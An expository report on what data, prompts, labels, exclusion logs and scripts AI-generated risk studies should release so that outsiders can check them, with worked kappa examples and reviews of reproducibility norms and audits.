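# Releasing data, taxonomies and labels with AI-generated risk studies

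## What an AI-generated risk study produces and what a checker needs

In an AI-generated risk study, a language model (a program that writes text by predicting what comes next) produces the risks, scenarios, labels or estimates that the study reports. Researchers ask the model what could go wrong if hospitals, banks or software firms adopted some AI system, and it returns hundreds or thousands of short scenarios. The researchers then sort the scenarios into categories, ask people or other models to rate them, and publish the totals.

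Each scenario is a machine-generated hypothesis, which is an untested claim proposed by a model about a possible risk, cause or remedy. To check what the study claims, people outside the team need validation artefacts as well as the finished paper. These are any files that help them check the claims, including prompts, model replies, category definitions, labels, counting scripts and a record of what the team discarded.

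### From source material to claim

In an invented example, a team wants to know what could go wrong when a hospital lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, book appointments. The team collects 40 descriptions of what booking clerks do, asks a model for five risk scenarios per description, and gets 200. It discards half, sorts the remaining 100 into categories, has two people judge whether each one is plausible, and concludes that delayed care is the main risk. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a National Academies report the US Congress requested, warns that choices about data and settings arise throughout a study and can affect its results. The booking study involves many such choices, including which scenarios to discard and how to categorize the rest.

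The source material limits which scenarios a study can produce. Descriptions from one large city hospital will yield few scenarios about rural patients with no telephone. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) drew its 8,356 workplace scenarios from computer-based tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, so they include little work away from a screen. A checker can spot such a gap from a list of the source items and the rule for including them.

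The next item is the prompt, the text that the team sends to the model. Most teams write a template with a gap for the source item and use a script to fill it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that prompt formatting alone can change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is for tasks with right answers, and the effect on a list of risks could be smaller or larger, but a team that asks for "severe" risks will probably get them. The files to publish are the template, some filled examples, the script that fills the template, and a prompt changelog, which is a dated list of revisions with the reason for each. Without the changelog, outsiders can't tell whether the team tried ten wordings and kept the one that produced the most alarming risks.

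A checker also needs a run record with the exact model version, every setting and the date. One product name often covers several versions, so the name alone is not enough. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) found that eight of the 85 papers they examined identified their model only in generic terms such as "ChatGPT". The settings include the temperature, which governs how much chance enters the choice of each word, and sometimes a seed, the number that starts the random draw.

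The raw output is the model's full reply, before any parsing, filtering or summarising. At this step the team decides how many times to run each prompt and which replies to keep. The model may have refused to answer for three of the 40 descriptions, or a second run may have given a duller list, and a checker can find this out only from an archive of every reply, including refusals. If an agent with tools did the work, the archive needs both an interaction log of prompts and replies and a runtime trace of each tool call with its result, a distinction Baltes and colleagues make. With both, a reader can work out whether a scenario came from the model itself or from a web page it fetched.

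Filtering can change a study's results in ways readers can't see. In the booking study, 100 scenarios were dropped before anyone rated them. If the team removed near-duplicates, it changed how often each kind of risk appears. If it removed scenarios that looked silly, the filter partly explains why raters later found most scenarios plausible. An exclusion log would show what happened by listing every dropped item, the reason, and the person or program that dropped it. The parsing script should be released with the log, because a script that fails on an oddly formatted reply accidentally excludes it. Some studies need very little processing at this stage. *When Stability Fails* (2026), a study of language models in scientific decision-making, computed its metrics directly from the raw outputs after parsing the format and extracting the sets of items, and released its prompts, raw outputs,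 evaluation scripts and reference tables together.

A taxonomy is a set of categories into which the team sorts the risks. The breadth of each category partly determines which risk ranks first. For example, "delayed care" may rank first only because it is a broad category, and would fall to third if the team split it into missed appointments and wrongly ranked emergencies. The checker needs the definition of every category and, ideally, the team's abandoned drafts of the taxonomy.

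Labels put the scenarios into those categories. A rater is a person or model that assigns labels or scores, and an LLM judge is a large language model in that role. Raters work from a codebook, the written rules for deciding which category or score an item gets, with examples and tie-breaks. If a model does the labelling, the team should also have reference labels, which are human labels to compare with the model's, because two models can label the same item differently. A checker can see how raters applied the codebook only from the labels for individual items.

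Whoever writes the script that counts scenarios has to decide whether a scenario with two categories counts twice, and whether an unrated scenario stays in the denominator. The design of a study can also fix the counts in advance. In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) had 50 records generated for each of 1,155 combinations of engineering subject, type of task and difficulty, for a total of 57,750. Readers are unlikely to mistake those equal shares for a fact about engineering. They could more easily make that mistake with risk scenarios, because the shares are unequal and look like findings. Risks to the functioning of society make up 0.4% of the scenarios in La Malfa and colleagues, who attribute the small share to having asked about one job task at a time.

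The last step is the claim. A count of labels can support the claim that delayed care is the most frequent label among 100 scenarios that one model wrote, but not the claim that delayed care is the main risk. La Malfa and colleagues warn that their frequencies describe the composition of their collection and do not estimate how often the risks occur in real workplaces. The useful file at this step is an index that links each number in the paper to the script and data column behind it.

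### The labelled matrix

The table of labels is the most useful of these files for a checker. This report calls it a "labelled matrix", which is a working term and not a standard one. It has one row per item and one column per category or rater, and each cell holds the label given. Five invented rows from the booking study could look like this.

| Scenario | Rater A: plausible? | Rater B: plausible? | LLM judge: plausible? | Delayed care | Privacy breach | Skill loss |
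|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 017: agent double-books a surgeon and one patient waits a month | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 031: agent reads a diagnosis to the wrong caller | yes | no | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 058: clerks forget how to sort urgent calls, and an outage delays treatment | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 074: agent trades appointment slots with another hospital's agent | no | no | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
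| 090: clerks stop checking referrals | yes | yes | (blank) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A 1 means the category applies, and a 0 means it does not. The blank cell is a rating the team never obtained, perhaps because the judge's reply failed to parse, and it should stay blank rather than be changed to 0. The category columns hold a single set of labels, and a fuller matrix would repeat these columns for each rater.

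Even with five rows, changing how scenarios are labeled and which are included can reverse the headline result, but a reader who has only the published totals cannot test this. In the table, delayed care has three scenarios and skill loss has two. If raters had to assign each scenario a single category based on its root cause, scenario 058 would count only as skill loss, and the two categories would tie at two each. If scenario 074, which neither human rater found plausible, were also dropped, skill loss would lead by two to one.

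Every filled cell in the judge's column contains "yes". The judge's labels therefore match people's labels perfectly on the scenarios that people also found plausible, but the judge may be unable to tell a plausible scenario from an implausible one.

### What "80% agreement" leaves out

Papers usually report how much raters agreed. The simplest measure is the share of items on which they gave the same answer. Suppose the two people in the booking study judged all 100 scenarios, with these results.

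| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 plus 10 scenarios, so agreement is 80%. That sounds respectable. But both raters say "yes" most of the time, and two people who say "yes" most of the time will often coincide without having read anything. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, traces the remedy to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who pointed out that raters who merely guess will still agree now and then and that a measure of reliability should allow for it. His statistic, Cohen's kappa, is

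κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the agreement that the raters reached and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. Rater A says "yes" to 80% of the scenarios and so does rater B. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would say "yes" to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of scenarios and both would say "no" to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and

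κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

The raters' agreement was 12 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common verbal scale labels kappas from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", although its cut-offs are based on opinion.

A paper that reports only "80% agreement" prevents this calculation, because the figure fits very different tables:

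| Both yes | Both no | A yes, B no | A no, B yes | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 66% | 0.41 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 68% | 0.375 |
| 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

In the bottom row, the raters agree slightly less often than chance would predict. They never agree that a scenario is implausible, which is what a reader would most like to know about. In the row with all 20 disagreements on one side, the raters differ because rater A is more lenient, and a clearer codebook might fix that. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching text on a University of York site, describes a starker case, in which an observer who always answers "No" appears to agree with a colleague as well as a conscientious observer does.

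Kappa also has faults, which are a reason to publish the matrix rather than a better summary. When nearly every answer is the same, kappa can be close to zero even though the raters rarely disagree. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports an example from health care. Eight raters each scored 20 observations per item, and the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more raters. On one item the raters agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.027. On several others every rater gave the same answer every time, and the researchers could not calculate kappa at all. *Assessing human–nature connection*, which describes an audit tool for wetlands, reports both percentage agreement and kappa because critics say the first overstates how well raters agree and the second understates it. It also uses a weighted kappa for ranked scores,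 which treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Risk studies often use five-point scales, so the choice of weights matters there too. A reader who has the full matrix can compute whichever of these measures suits the question.

### Checking the numbers and checking the risk

Recomputing kappa from someone else's table is one of several kinds of check, and the terms for them are inconsistent. The National Academies define reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each collected their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computer science, distinguishes the two by whether the second team uses the original authors' artefacts or builds its own. Angermeir and colleagues adopted the Association's wording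 but found that their attempts to repeat studies fitted neither definition, because the commercial models had changed in the meantime and the published packages were incomplete.

The materials needed to check an AI-generated risk study depend on the type of check. Reproduction means running the study's scripts on its own data to see whether they produce the reported numbers. It requires the archived outputs or the matrix, the scripts, and a list of the software versions the scripts depend on, which teams tend to forget. Angermeir and colleagues examined 18 software-engineering papers whose packages looked complete. Only five were complete and runnable, and none of those five reproduced fully. Missing scripts and unstated software versions were the most common obstacles.

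Reanalysis means using a study's data with different rules, labels or statistics. The re-sorting of scenario 058 above was a small reanalysis. A checker needs the codebook and the labels for each item, plus the raw outputs and the exclusion log to undo the filter. Totals don't help. A study can reproduce exactly and still fail reanalysis, because rerunning a script repeats any counting error in it.

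Replication means repeating the study with newly collected data. In this field that usually means sending the prompts again, to the same model or another, and having raters label the new outputs. A checker needs the source list, prompt templates, run record and codebook to do this. The old outputs are not necessary, but without them the checker can compare the new scenarios with the old ones only through the summary figures.

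Reproducing a risk study's result does not show that the risk is real. Suppose a second team reruns the booking study, gets the same scenarios, applies the same codebook and again finds that delayed care ranks first. The team has learned that the model reliably writes such stories, which it might do because its training text is full of complaints about hospital waiting lists. To find out whether booking agents delay care, someone has to compare hospital waiting times before and after an agent arrives, read incident reports, or watch a test agent handle a crowded calendar. None of that evidence is in the study's files, however open they are. The National Academies caution that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct, and that a single failed one does not conclusively refute it. The second point matters as much as the first in a risk study, because a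 sloppy study that can't be repeated may still have identified a real danger.

The files still help a little with that last question. The full text of scenario 017 names an agent, an action and a harm, so a hospital could look for that scenario in its booking logs, which it couldn't do from the phrase "delayed care, 34%" alone. La Malfa and colleagues also call for checking their generated scenarios against field studies and incident reports.

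### Cheap output, varying runs and withdrawn models

Much of this applies to any study in which people sort and count things. Machine generation makes the records more important, partly because output costs little. For four of the five studies that Angermeir and colleagues managed to run, 30 repetitions cost roughly $30 to $40. A team can therefore produce dozens of versions of its data and publish one of them, whereas organisers would not repeat a two-day expert workshop 30 times to choose the best list. The volume of output also means that hardly anyone reads all of it, sometimes not even the researchers, so a sample that outsiders can draw from the raw outputs is a better safeguard than a handful of examples in the paper.

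The output also varies between runs. Temperature accounts for part of this, and many researchers set it to zero so that the model always picks the likeliest next word. Baltes and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee identical output. Graphics processors round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers also process prompts in batches, which can alter the arithmetic between runs. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may differ. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines this effect in the probabilities themselves rather than in the finished text. The effect on a study's results can be large. One of the reruns by Angermeir and colleagues, on finding security flaws in code, used the same prompt design and model version for 30 runs. Precision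 (the share of flagged items that really had a flaw) ranged from 50% to 82%, and accuracy only from 50% to 54%, so a single published run could have fallen anywhere in those ranges.

Some teams respond by freezing their data. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of how well models propose research that evidence could refute, archived every raw reply and had all its analysis scripts read from the archive, so that every later step gives the same result each time. This is good practice, but it doesn't show whether a second batch of replies would have resembled the first. Archiving several runs per prompt would show that, at the prices above.

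Companies replace and withdraw models, and at least four of the 18 packages that Angermeir and colleagues tried depended on a model that was no longer available. Most of one study on summarising computer code had used a withdrawn OpenAI model, so nobody can now rerun that part. Even while a model family is still on sale, results can be hard to check if the exact version wasn't recorded. Another paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of its Python programs correctly into other languages but did not specify which version of GPT-4 it had used. Angermeir and colleagues picked a version, ran the experiment 15 times, and never got above 56%. No one can tell whether the original figure was wrong or came from a different version.

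*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, provides files for two purposes. Readers can use the stored measurements to reproduce the published numbers, and the protocol and code to repeat the study on newer models. Baltes and colleagues compare the stored replies to interview transcripts, since a person asked the same question two months later may also answer differently. The comparison is apt, although an interviewer can usually find the same person again, which may not be possible with a model.

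## What written norms ask for, and how often safety papers comply

Researchers wrote most of the norms on sharing data and code before studies used language models to generate thousands of risk scenarios. Teams running such studies therefore have to work out how rules for experiments, scientific databases and image collections apply to model outputs. Journals and conferences enforce some of these rules, and several teams have checked how often papers follow them.

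### Where the norms came from

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought governed science, and two of them are relevant to publishing files. Communalism means that scientists share their findings openly, and organised scepticism means that they test one another's claims before accepting them. Navaie (2026) starts from Merton's list to propose a code for safety research in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. The list is too general to determine which files a team should publish, but later norms partly answer that question.

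Wilkinson and colleagues published the FAIR principles for scientific data in 2016. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. To meet the principles, a dataset needs a permanent identifier, a searchable description, a standard way to retrieve it, a format that other software can read, a licence, and a record of where the data came from. FAIR data don't have to be open and can sit behind a login as long as the conditions of access are clear. The principles also don't specify which data a researcher should release. The booking study's table of totals could have an identifier, a licence and an excellent description, and a reader still couldn't recompute kappa from it.

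*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2021) deals more directly with labels. It proposes that the makers of a dataset answer a standard list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and who will maintain it. The list includes whether each item has a label, whether the makers kept the raw data as well as the cleaned version, and whether others can get the software used to clean and label the data. A datasheet is a form of disclosure, so the makers can answer "no" to all three and still complete it.

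Journals more often refer to the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) Guidelines, which date from 2015 and have more than 5,000 signatories. Grant, Corker and colleagues (2026), in *TOP 2025*, describe the current version, which took effect in 2025. It covers seven research practices. Four of them concern the study's registration, its protocol, its analysis plan and its use of a reporting guideline, and the other three concern materials, data and analytic code. A journal or funder can ask for each practice in one of three ways:

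- **Disclosed:** the researchers state whether the data are available and, if so, where.
- **Shared and Cited:** they cite data that they or others have deposited in a trusted repository, using a permanent identifier.
- **Certified:** an independent party confirms that the deposit and its documentation follow best practice for that type of data.

The same applies to materials and code. A paper can satisfy "Disclosed" by stating that its data are unavailable, so readers can't infer much from a journal's announcement that it follows TOP unless the journal names the category.

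None of the seven practices is specifically about labels. In the booking study, the labels would count as data, and the prompt template and codebook would presumably count as materials. The team could deposit one final label per scenario, without saying who assigned it, and reasonably claim to have shared its data.

TOP 2025 also covers checks by independent parties, who can check that the results reproduce from the deposited data and code, or that the final report matches the registration and the plan. The study types that Grant and colleagues list include the multiverse study, in which one team repeats an analysis under many different but reasonable choices. In a "many analysts" study, separate teams analyse the same dataset. A labelled matrix would suit either design. For instance, a multiverse study would run the analysis with scenario 058 counted under one category, and again with it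 counted under two.

Experience with the 2015 version of the guidelines shows how scoring openness can go wrong. Grant and colleagues report that users took its ranked levels to mean that stricter was always better, whatever the study. A separate scheme, TOP Factor, added up a journal's levels into one number, but later work found problems with the scores' reliability because raters struggled to match journal policies to the standards. Grant and colleagues also cite an association between stricter journal policies and more transparent research. The Center for Open Science (COS), which maintains the guidelines, reports in *Announcing a new resource for journals and publishers* that papers in journals with strong data and code policies were more readily reproducible. Neither finding shows that the policies caused the improvement, because careful authors may prefer strict journals.

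Artefact badges go further than disclosure because someone outside the team tries the files. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes how computer-security conferences award them. Authors submit code, data and instructions, and independent reviewers grant badges if the code is available, if it runs, or if it produces the claimed results. Participation is optional at many leading security conferences. Reviewers could rerun the booking study's counting script and award the badge without reading a scenario or checking whether the codebook makes sense.

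### What one large conference asks in 2026

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, makes every author complete a checklist. The version in the NeurIPS (2026) paper template has 16 questions. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and add a sentence or two of justification. The organisers reject papers without the checklist and publish the answers with accepted papers.

One question is whether the paper gives open access to data and code. Authors should explain how to get the raw, preprocessed, intermediate and generated data, which in a risk study would include the model's replies. But they may answer "no", and reviewers can't reject a paper merely for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark. The reproducibility question is stricter. Authors must offer some reasonable way to reproduce or verify their results, even if they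 used a closed commercial model, and according to the guidance, a "no" will be poorly received.

Two other questions set different requirements for human and machine raters. Authors who employ people must include the full instructions they gave them and details of any pay. Authors who use a language model as an important or unusual part of their method must describe that use, but the question doesn't require them to include the prompts. If the booking study's team used two people and an LLM judge, it would have to print the people's instructions, but it would have to print the judge's prompt only if a reviewer thought it necessary for reproducing the result. That is a large omission for a study in which a model also wrote the scenarios.

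The checklist's closest equivalent to a prompt changelog is its question on computing resources, where authors should say whether the whole project, including preliminary and failed runs, used more computing than the reported experiments. A team that tried ten wordings would have to disclose that it used extra computing, but not that it tried ten wordings.

In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) encourages researchers who release new datasets to use a repository that preserves data for the long term, a permanent identifier and a standard metadata format, or to explain why they can't. For its evaluations and datasets track, NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to make their data available with a description in Croissant, a machine-readable format for documenting datasets, and to include some responsible-AI fields in that description. The track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), warn in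 *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that reviewers will see a flag on any dataset submission that lacks these fields.

As a result, a team faces stricter requirements if it presents 100 generated scenarios as a dataset than if it reports percentages computed from them as a finding. This seems backwards for risk studies, because readers of a dataset can at least inspect the items. NeurIPS only strongly recommends sharing code, even for the reproducibility papers it will host in 2026.

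### A code written for safety research

Navaie argues that safety research needs stricter norms than the rest of machine learning. A paper on a new capability has to show that a system can do something, usually on average, while a safety paper often has to show that a system won't do something, even in rare cases or when someone tries to provoke it. Navaie borrows the principle from aviation and other high-risk engineering that evidence must be stronger when a failure would be worse and less reversible. The eight principles of the resulting Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA) aim to make claims auditable, so that outsiders can reconstruct and contest them. Navaie notes that a system can still be unsafe even if the paper describing it complies in full.

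Coders score a paper on each principle as absent (0), partial (1) or met (2). They may use only the paper, its appendices and the files it links to. A promise that data are "available on request" doesn't count unless the authors give a concrete way to get them. When in doubt, coders give the lower score. Four of the principles apply most directly to released files.

| Principle | Partial (1) | Met (2) |
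|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Some files, or a description good enough to rebuild the work, but with gaps or unstable links | Enough code, data and evaluation scripts for meaningful scrutiny, or a documented restriction |
| Full reporting | Some limitations, basic funding details, some version history | Failures and null results beside successes, outcomes specified in advance, all funding and privileged access, a public channel for corrections |
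| Independent verification | Strong checks by the original team only | Replication by another team, structured testing by outsiders, or a release package built for hostile checking |
| Artefact stewardship | Files without version numbers, a permanent identifier or a list of required software | All of these, plus a licence, notes on provenance and a statement of who maintains the files |

The remaining principles concern matching claims to evidence, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail), recording uncertainty, and telling decision-makers what a result does and doesn't imply.

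Full reporting would change the booking study most. The team would have to say before labelling that it planned to rank categories by number of scenarios, or explain afterwards why it chose that measure. If it also tried ranking them by severity and found nothing interesting, it would have to report that too. The code does not explicitly ask for item-level labels, so a coder would have to decide whether "meaningful scrutiny" is possible without them.

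The rubric's summary and detailed codebook set different thresholds for independent verification. Under the summary, a release package designed to help others challenge a result counts only if it includes both a clear protocol and evidence that someone has used it. The codebook requires only one of the two. A team that publishes a clear protocol nobody has used therefore passes under the codebook but fails under the summary. This difference could decide many scores, because authors control whether they publish a protocol but not whether anyone uses it.

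Navaie expects some authors to comply in form only and proposes seven measures against it. Journals, conferences and funders would pick accepted papers at random, check that the promised files exist and match the description, and publish the overall results. Every author would face some risk of being checked, but at a venue that checks one paper in twenty, a team with fake files would still have a 95% chance of avoiding a check. A lottery would also select some of the more serious safety claims for a third party to reproduce or test adversarially.

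Authors would also publish a list of file hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing one character of the file gives a different string. If the booking study's team quietly altered 20 labels after a critic complained, anyone could recompute the hash and notice. Readers couldn't use hashes to detect changes the team made before release. A public issue tracker with a stated policy on corrections would let readers report mistakes and see whether the authors answered. The other measures are a public log of restrictions, a minimum set of details for every red-team report, and disclosure of any access to models or computing that outsiders lack.

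A laboratory that adopted all this alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoid. Navaie therefore looks to institutions that can impose the duties on everyone at once. Conferences could make them a condition of acceptance, regulators could write them into codes of practice, and funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. None of this has been tried yet. Navaie describes the code as a well-specified proposal, not a validated intervention, and plans to compare papers that follow such practices with similar papers that don't.

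### Where generated hypotheses fall

The duties depend on what kind of claim a paper makes.

| Tier | Claims covered | Minimum duties |
|---|---|---|
| T0, exploratory | Early conceptual work, hypothesis generation, claims unrelated to deployment | Mark conjectures clearly, keep an uncertainty register, disclose conflicts of interest |
| T1, research | Empirical claims that people use to steer research agendas | Preregistration or an analysis plan, full reporting including null results, a replication package |
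| T2, safety | Claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure | Adversarial verification or independent replication, a red-team report, rules for withheld material, an uncertainty audit |
| T3, deployment-critical | Claims that justify deployment or governance decisions | All eight principles, unless a documented exception applies |

Hypothesis generation is in the lowest tier, so a team that asks a model to suggest risks doesn't have to release a replication package. It does have to tell readers that the risks are conjectures and keep an uncertainty register, which is a structured list of assumptions, known unknowns and ways the work could be wrong. For the booking study, the register might include the assumption that 40 descriptions cover what clerks do, the unknown effect of running the prompts again, and the chance that the filter removed real dangers because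 they sounded odd. These warnings are useful, but a reader couldn't use them to redo the study's counts.

There is a good case for asking so little. Anyone can test a clearly stated hypothesis, whoever or whatever proposed it. If a model generates the hypothesis that clerks will forget how to sort urgent calls, a hospital can watch for that in the next outage, and the wording of the prompt won't affect what it finds. An untested hypothesis does little harm as long as readers know it is untested. Preparing files takes time, often for ideas that come to nothing, and Navaie asks whether strict requirements might deter exploratory research and favour well-funded laboratories. If every published list of worries needed code and logs, people would probably publish fewer lists, which would be a poor outcome when the aim is to find dangers nobody has thought of.

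The case weakens once the team starts counting. "Booking agents may delay care" is a conjecture about hospitals, but "Delayed care is the most frequent category among our 100 scenarios" is an empirical claim about a body of text. A parsing error or a scenario counted twice could make it false, and observing hospitals wouldn't reveal the mistake. Readers can judge a list of ten hypotheses by reading it, but with thousands of scenarios they have to rely on the totals. A funder might take the small share of societal risks in La Malfa and colleagues' collection as a sign that those risks are low priority, despite the paper's explanation for it. Calling the scenarios conjecture on the first page doesn't prevent this, because the funder may accept that each scenario is speculative and still trust the percentage.

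A count can move up in Navaie's tiers because they depend on the type of claim and its stakes. T1 covers empirical claims that people use to steer research agendas, and many readers will use a ranked list of risks that way. But authors can't know when they publish who will rely on their ranking. By the time a ministry quotes it, the provider may have withdrawn the model and the team may have deleted the replies.

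The lottery doesn't solve this problem because it draws only from T2 and T3, which excludes ordinary research claims and any claim presented as exploratory. Navaie argues that choosing claims by lottery stops a laboratory from avoiding verification by presenting its strongest claims as lower-tier ones, but this doesn't work if the lower tier is outside the draw.

A sensible rule would leave each individual scenario at T0 and put any total, percentage or ranking computed from the scenarios at T1. The added work is limited because T1 requires a replication package, not an actual replication. A team that generated its scenarios with a script should already have the prompts, replies and labels on disk, so most of the extra work is documenting them. The analysis plan is harder to provide, because teams often design their taxonomy only after reading what the model wrote. They could settle the plan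 after drafting the taxonomy on a small sample and before labelling the rest, and report that they did so.

### Two small audits of alignment papers

Navaie tried twice to measure current practice. In a pilot, Navaie used five yes-or-no markers to code ten papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue acceptable goals. Four were about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's preferences. Three were about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about the inner workings of models, and one about robustness to unusual or hostile inputs.

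| Marker | Papers with it, out of 10 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 40% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 10% | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0 | 0% | 0–27.8% |
| Stated uncertainty or remaining risk | 9 | 90% | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 10% | 1.8–40.4% |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, which behave better than the usual formula when samples are small. If none of *n* papers has a feature, the upper limit is

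z² / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With ten papers this gives 3.84 / 13.84, or 27.8%. Finding no independent verification in ten papers is therefore compatible with a field in which a quarter of papers have it. Navaie has registered a full study of at least 30 papers with two coders. If that study also found none, the upper limit would drop to 11.4%.

Navaie considers the pilot's upper limit low enough to establish that independent verification is not common, even allowing for some undercounting. But the interval doesn't allow for undercounting. It accounts only for chance in the choice of papers and assumes that the coder made no mistakes, and with one coder nobody can estimate how many there were. Also, a paper meets the marker only if it cites a replication, audit or outside red-team study, and other teams usually replicate a paper after it comes out. The zero is therefore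 better evidence about what authors arrange before publication than about whether anyone ever checks their work.

Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations substantively. Navaie points out that this is a low bar, since a few honest paragraphs are enough.

For the second exercise, Navaie applied the 0–1–2 rubric to eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023, chosen to cover different kinds of alignment research. One author did most of the scoring. Another coder independently scored three of the papers on all eight principles, which gave 24 pairs of scores to compare. The coders agreed on 20 of them (83%), and weighted kappa was 0.79.

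Here the weights are quadratic, so a 0 against a 2 counts as four times the disagreement of a 0 against a 1. The figure therefore depends heavily on a few cells. If all four disagreements were by a single step and the chance-expected disagreement stays fixed, one more single-step disagreement would lower kappa from 0.79 to about 0.74. Changing one of the existing four to a 0 against a 2 would instead lower kappa to about 0.63. Navaie accordingly presents the result as a sign that a second person can apply the rubric, and does not claim to have validated the rubric.

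In every group of papers, the average score was 0 for both full reporting and recording uncertainty in a structured way. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero in all groups, but this doesn't match the published averages. The two red-teaming papers did average 0, but the four RLHF papers averaged 0.75, and the single papers on inner workings and on robustness each scored 1. A score of 1 means that the original team checked its own work well, so outsiders may still have verified none of the eight papers.

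The averages don't show how many papers met the threshold. If four papers average 0.75, for example, three may have scored 1 and the other 0, so that none met it. Or one may have scored 2, one 1 and two 0, so that one did. A table of all 64 scores would show how many did, and it would take up less than a page.

### Larger audits of neighbouring fields

Olszewski and colleagues carried out a much larger check on papers about AI in computer security. Heye and colleagues, who reuse the resulting dataset, report that it took more than eight person-years to examine 744 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 of the papers, or 40%, came with artefacts, and about 57% of those artefacts had a Readme file with instructions for setting up and running the code. Olszewski and colleagues managed to run 46% of the artefacts, and they reproduced the published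 results with 20% of the repositories they tested. If that 20% refers to all 298 artefacts, they reproduced the results of about 60 of the 744 papers, or 8%. If it refers only to the artefacts that ran, they reproduced the results of about 27, or 4%.

These papers mostly predate the wide use of language models, and they study AI used in security, not AI safety. A risk study with 100 scenarios and a counting script should be much easier to rerun than a system for detecting network intrusions. The share of papers with a Readme is probably the figure that applies best to risk studies, because writing instructions is tedious in any field.

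The eight person-years also give some idea of how much work Navaie's spot audits involve. At 220 working days a year, they come to more than two days per paper, or nearly six days per artefact if the papers without artefacts took no time. Heye and colleagues tried to reduce this work with a set of tools built on language models. Their agent set up 28% of the runnable artefacts without help, and the combined tools correctly classified more than 72% of the papers as reproducible or not. One of the tools rates a paper from its text and Readme alone, so authors could learn to write in ways that raise the rating. Heye and colleagues could measure these results only because Olszewski and colleagues had recorded item-level labels, with a judgement for each paper.

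Release practices don't seem to improve by themselves. Liu and colleagues, also cited by Heye and colleagues, studied 2,196 software-engineering papers and 1,487 artefacts from 2017 to 2022 and found no significant improvement in overall artefact quality. Many of the README files lacked clear instructions and examples.

A more recent audit, *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026), examined 2,214 papers on open language models that were compact or derived from existing models. It assessed whether a librarian could identify, link and preserve what each paper had released. The audit found some useful evidence for 90.7% of the papers. Only 18.1% combined usable evidence about the parent model with a concrete release, and 6.1% had both an explicit release package and a direct link between paper and repository.

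Lu and colleagues read public records and did not run any code, so even the 6.1% may include files that don't work. They used a language model to pull candidate evidence out of the papers, applied written rules to assign the final labels, and had experts check samples. The experts confirmed the type of model in 256 of 300 cases. They could confirm exactly which model another was derived from in only 56 of 200, and Lu and colleagues limited their claims accordingly. Openness looks nearly universal or almost nonexistent depending on whether one cites the 90.7% or the 6.1%. The 10% for transparency in Navaie's pilot and the 40% with artefacts in the security papers may also differ partly because they use different measures.

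All of these audits concern code, data, models and documentation in general, so they give no rate for the release of raw model replies, item-level labels or exclusion logs. Exclusion logs may be the easiest to neglect. In the literature review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, Le (2026) checked an earlier synthesis that had supplied 49 of the review's sources. All 49 references were genuine, but the synthesis also reported finding 400 records, screening 200, excluding 150 and including 50, which would mean that nobody rejected a paper after reading it in full. Le found that implausible and refused to repeat the figures. Le's review recommends publishing the complete search record but, as Le acknowledges, does not yet include one.

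## Open risk databases and taxonomies, and what reuse has shown

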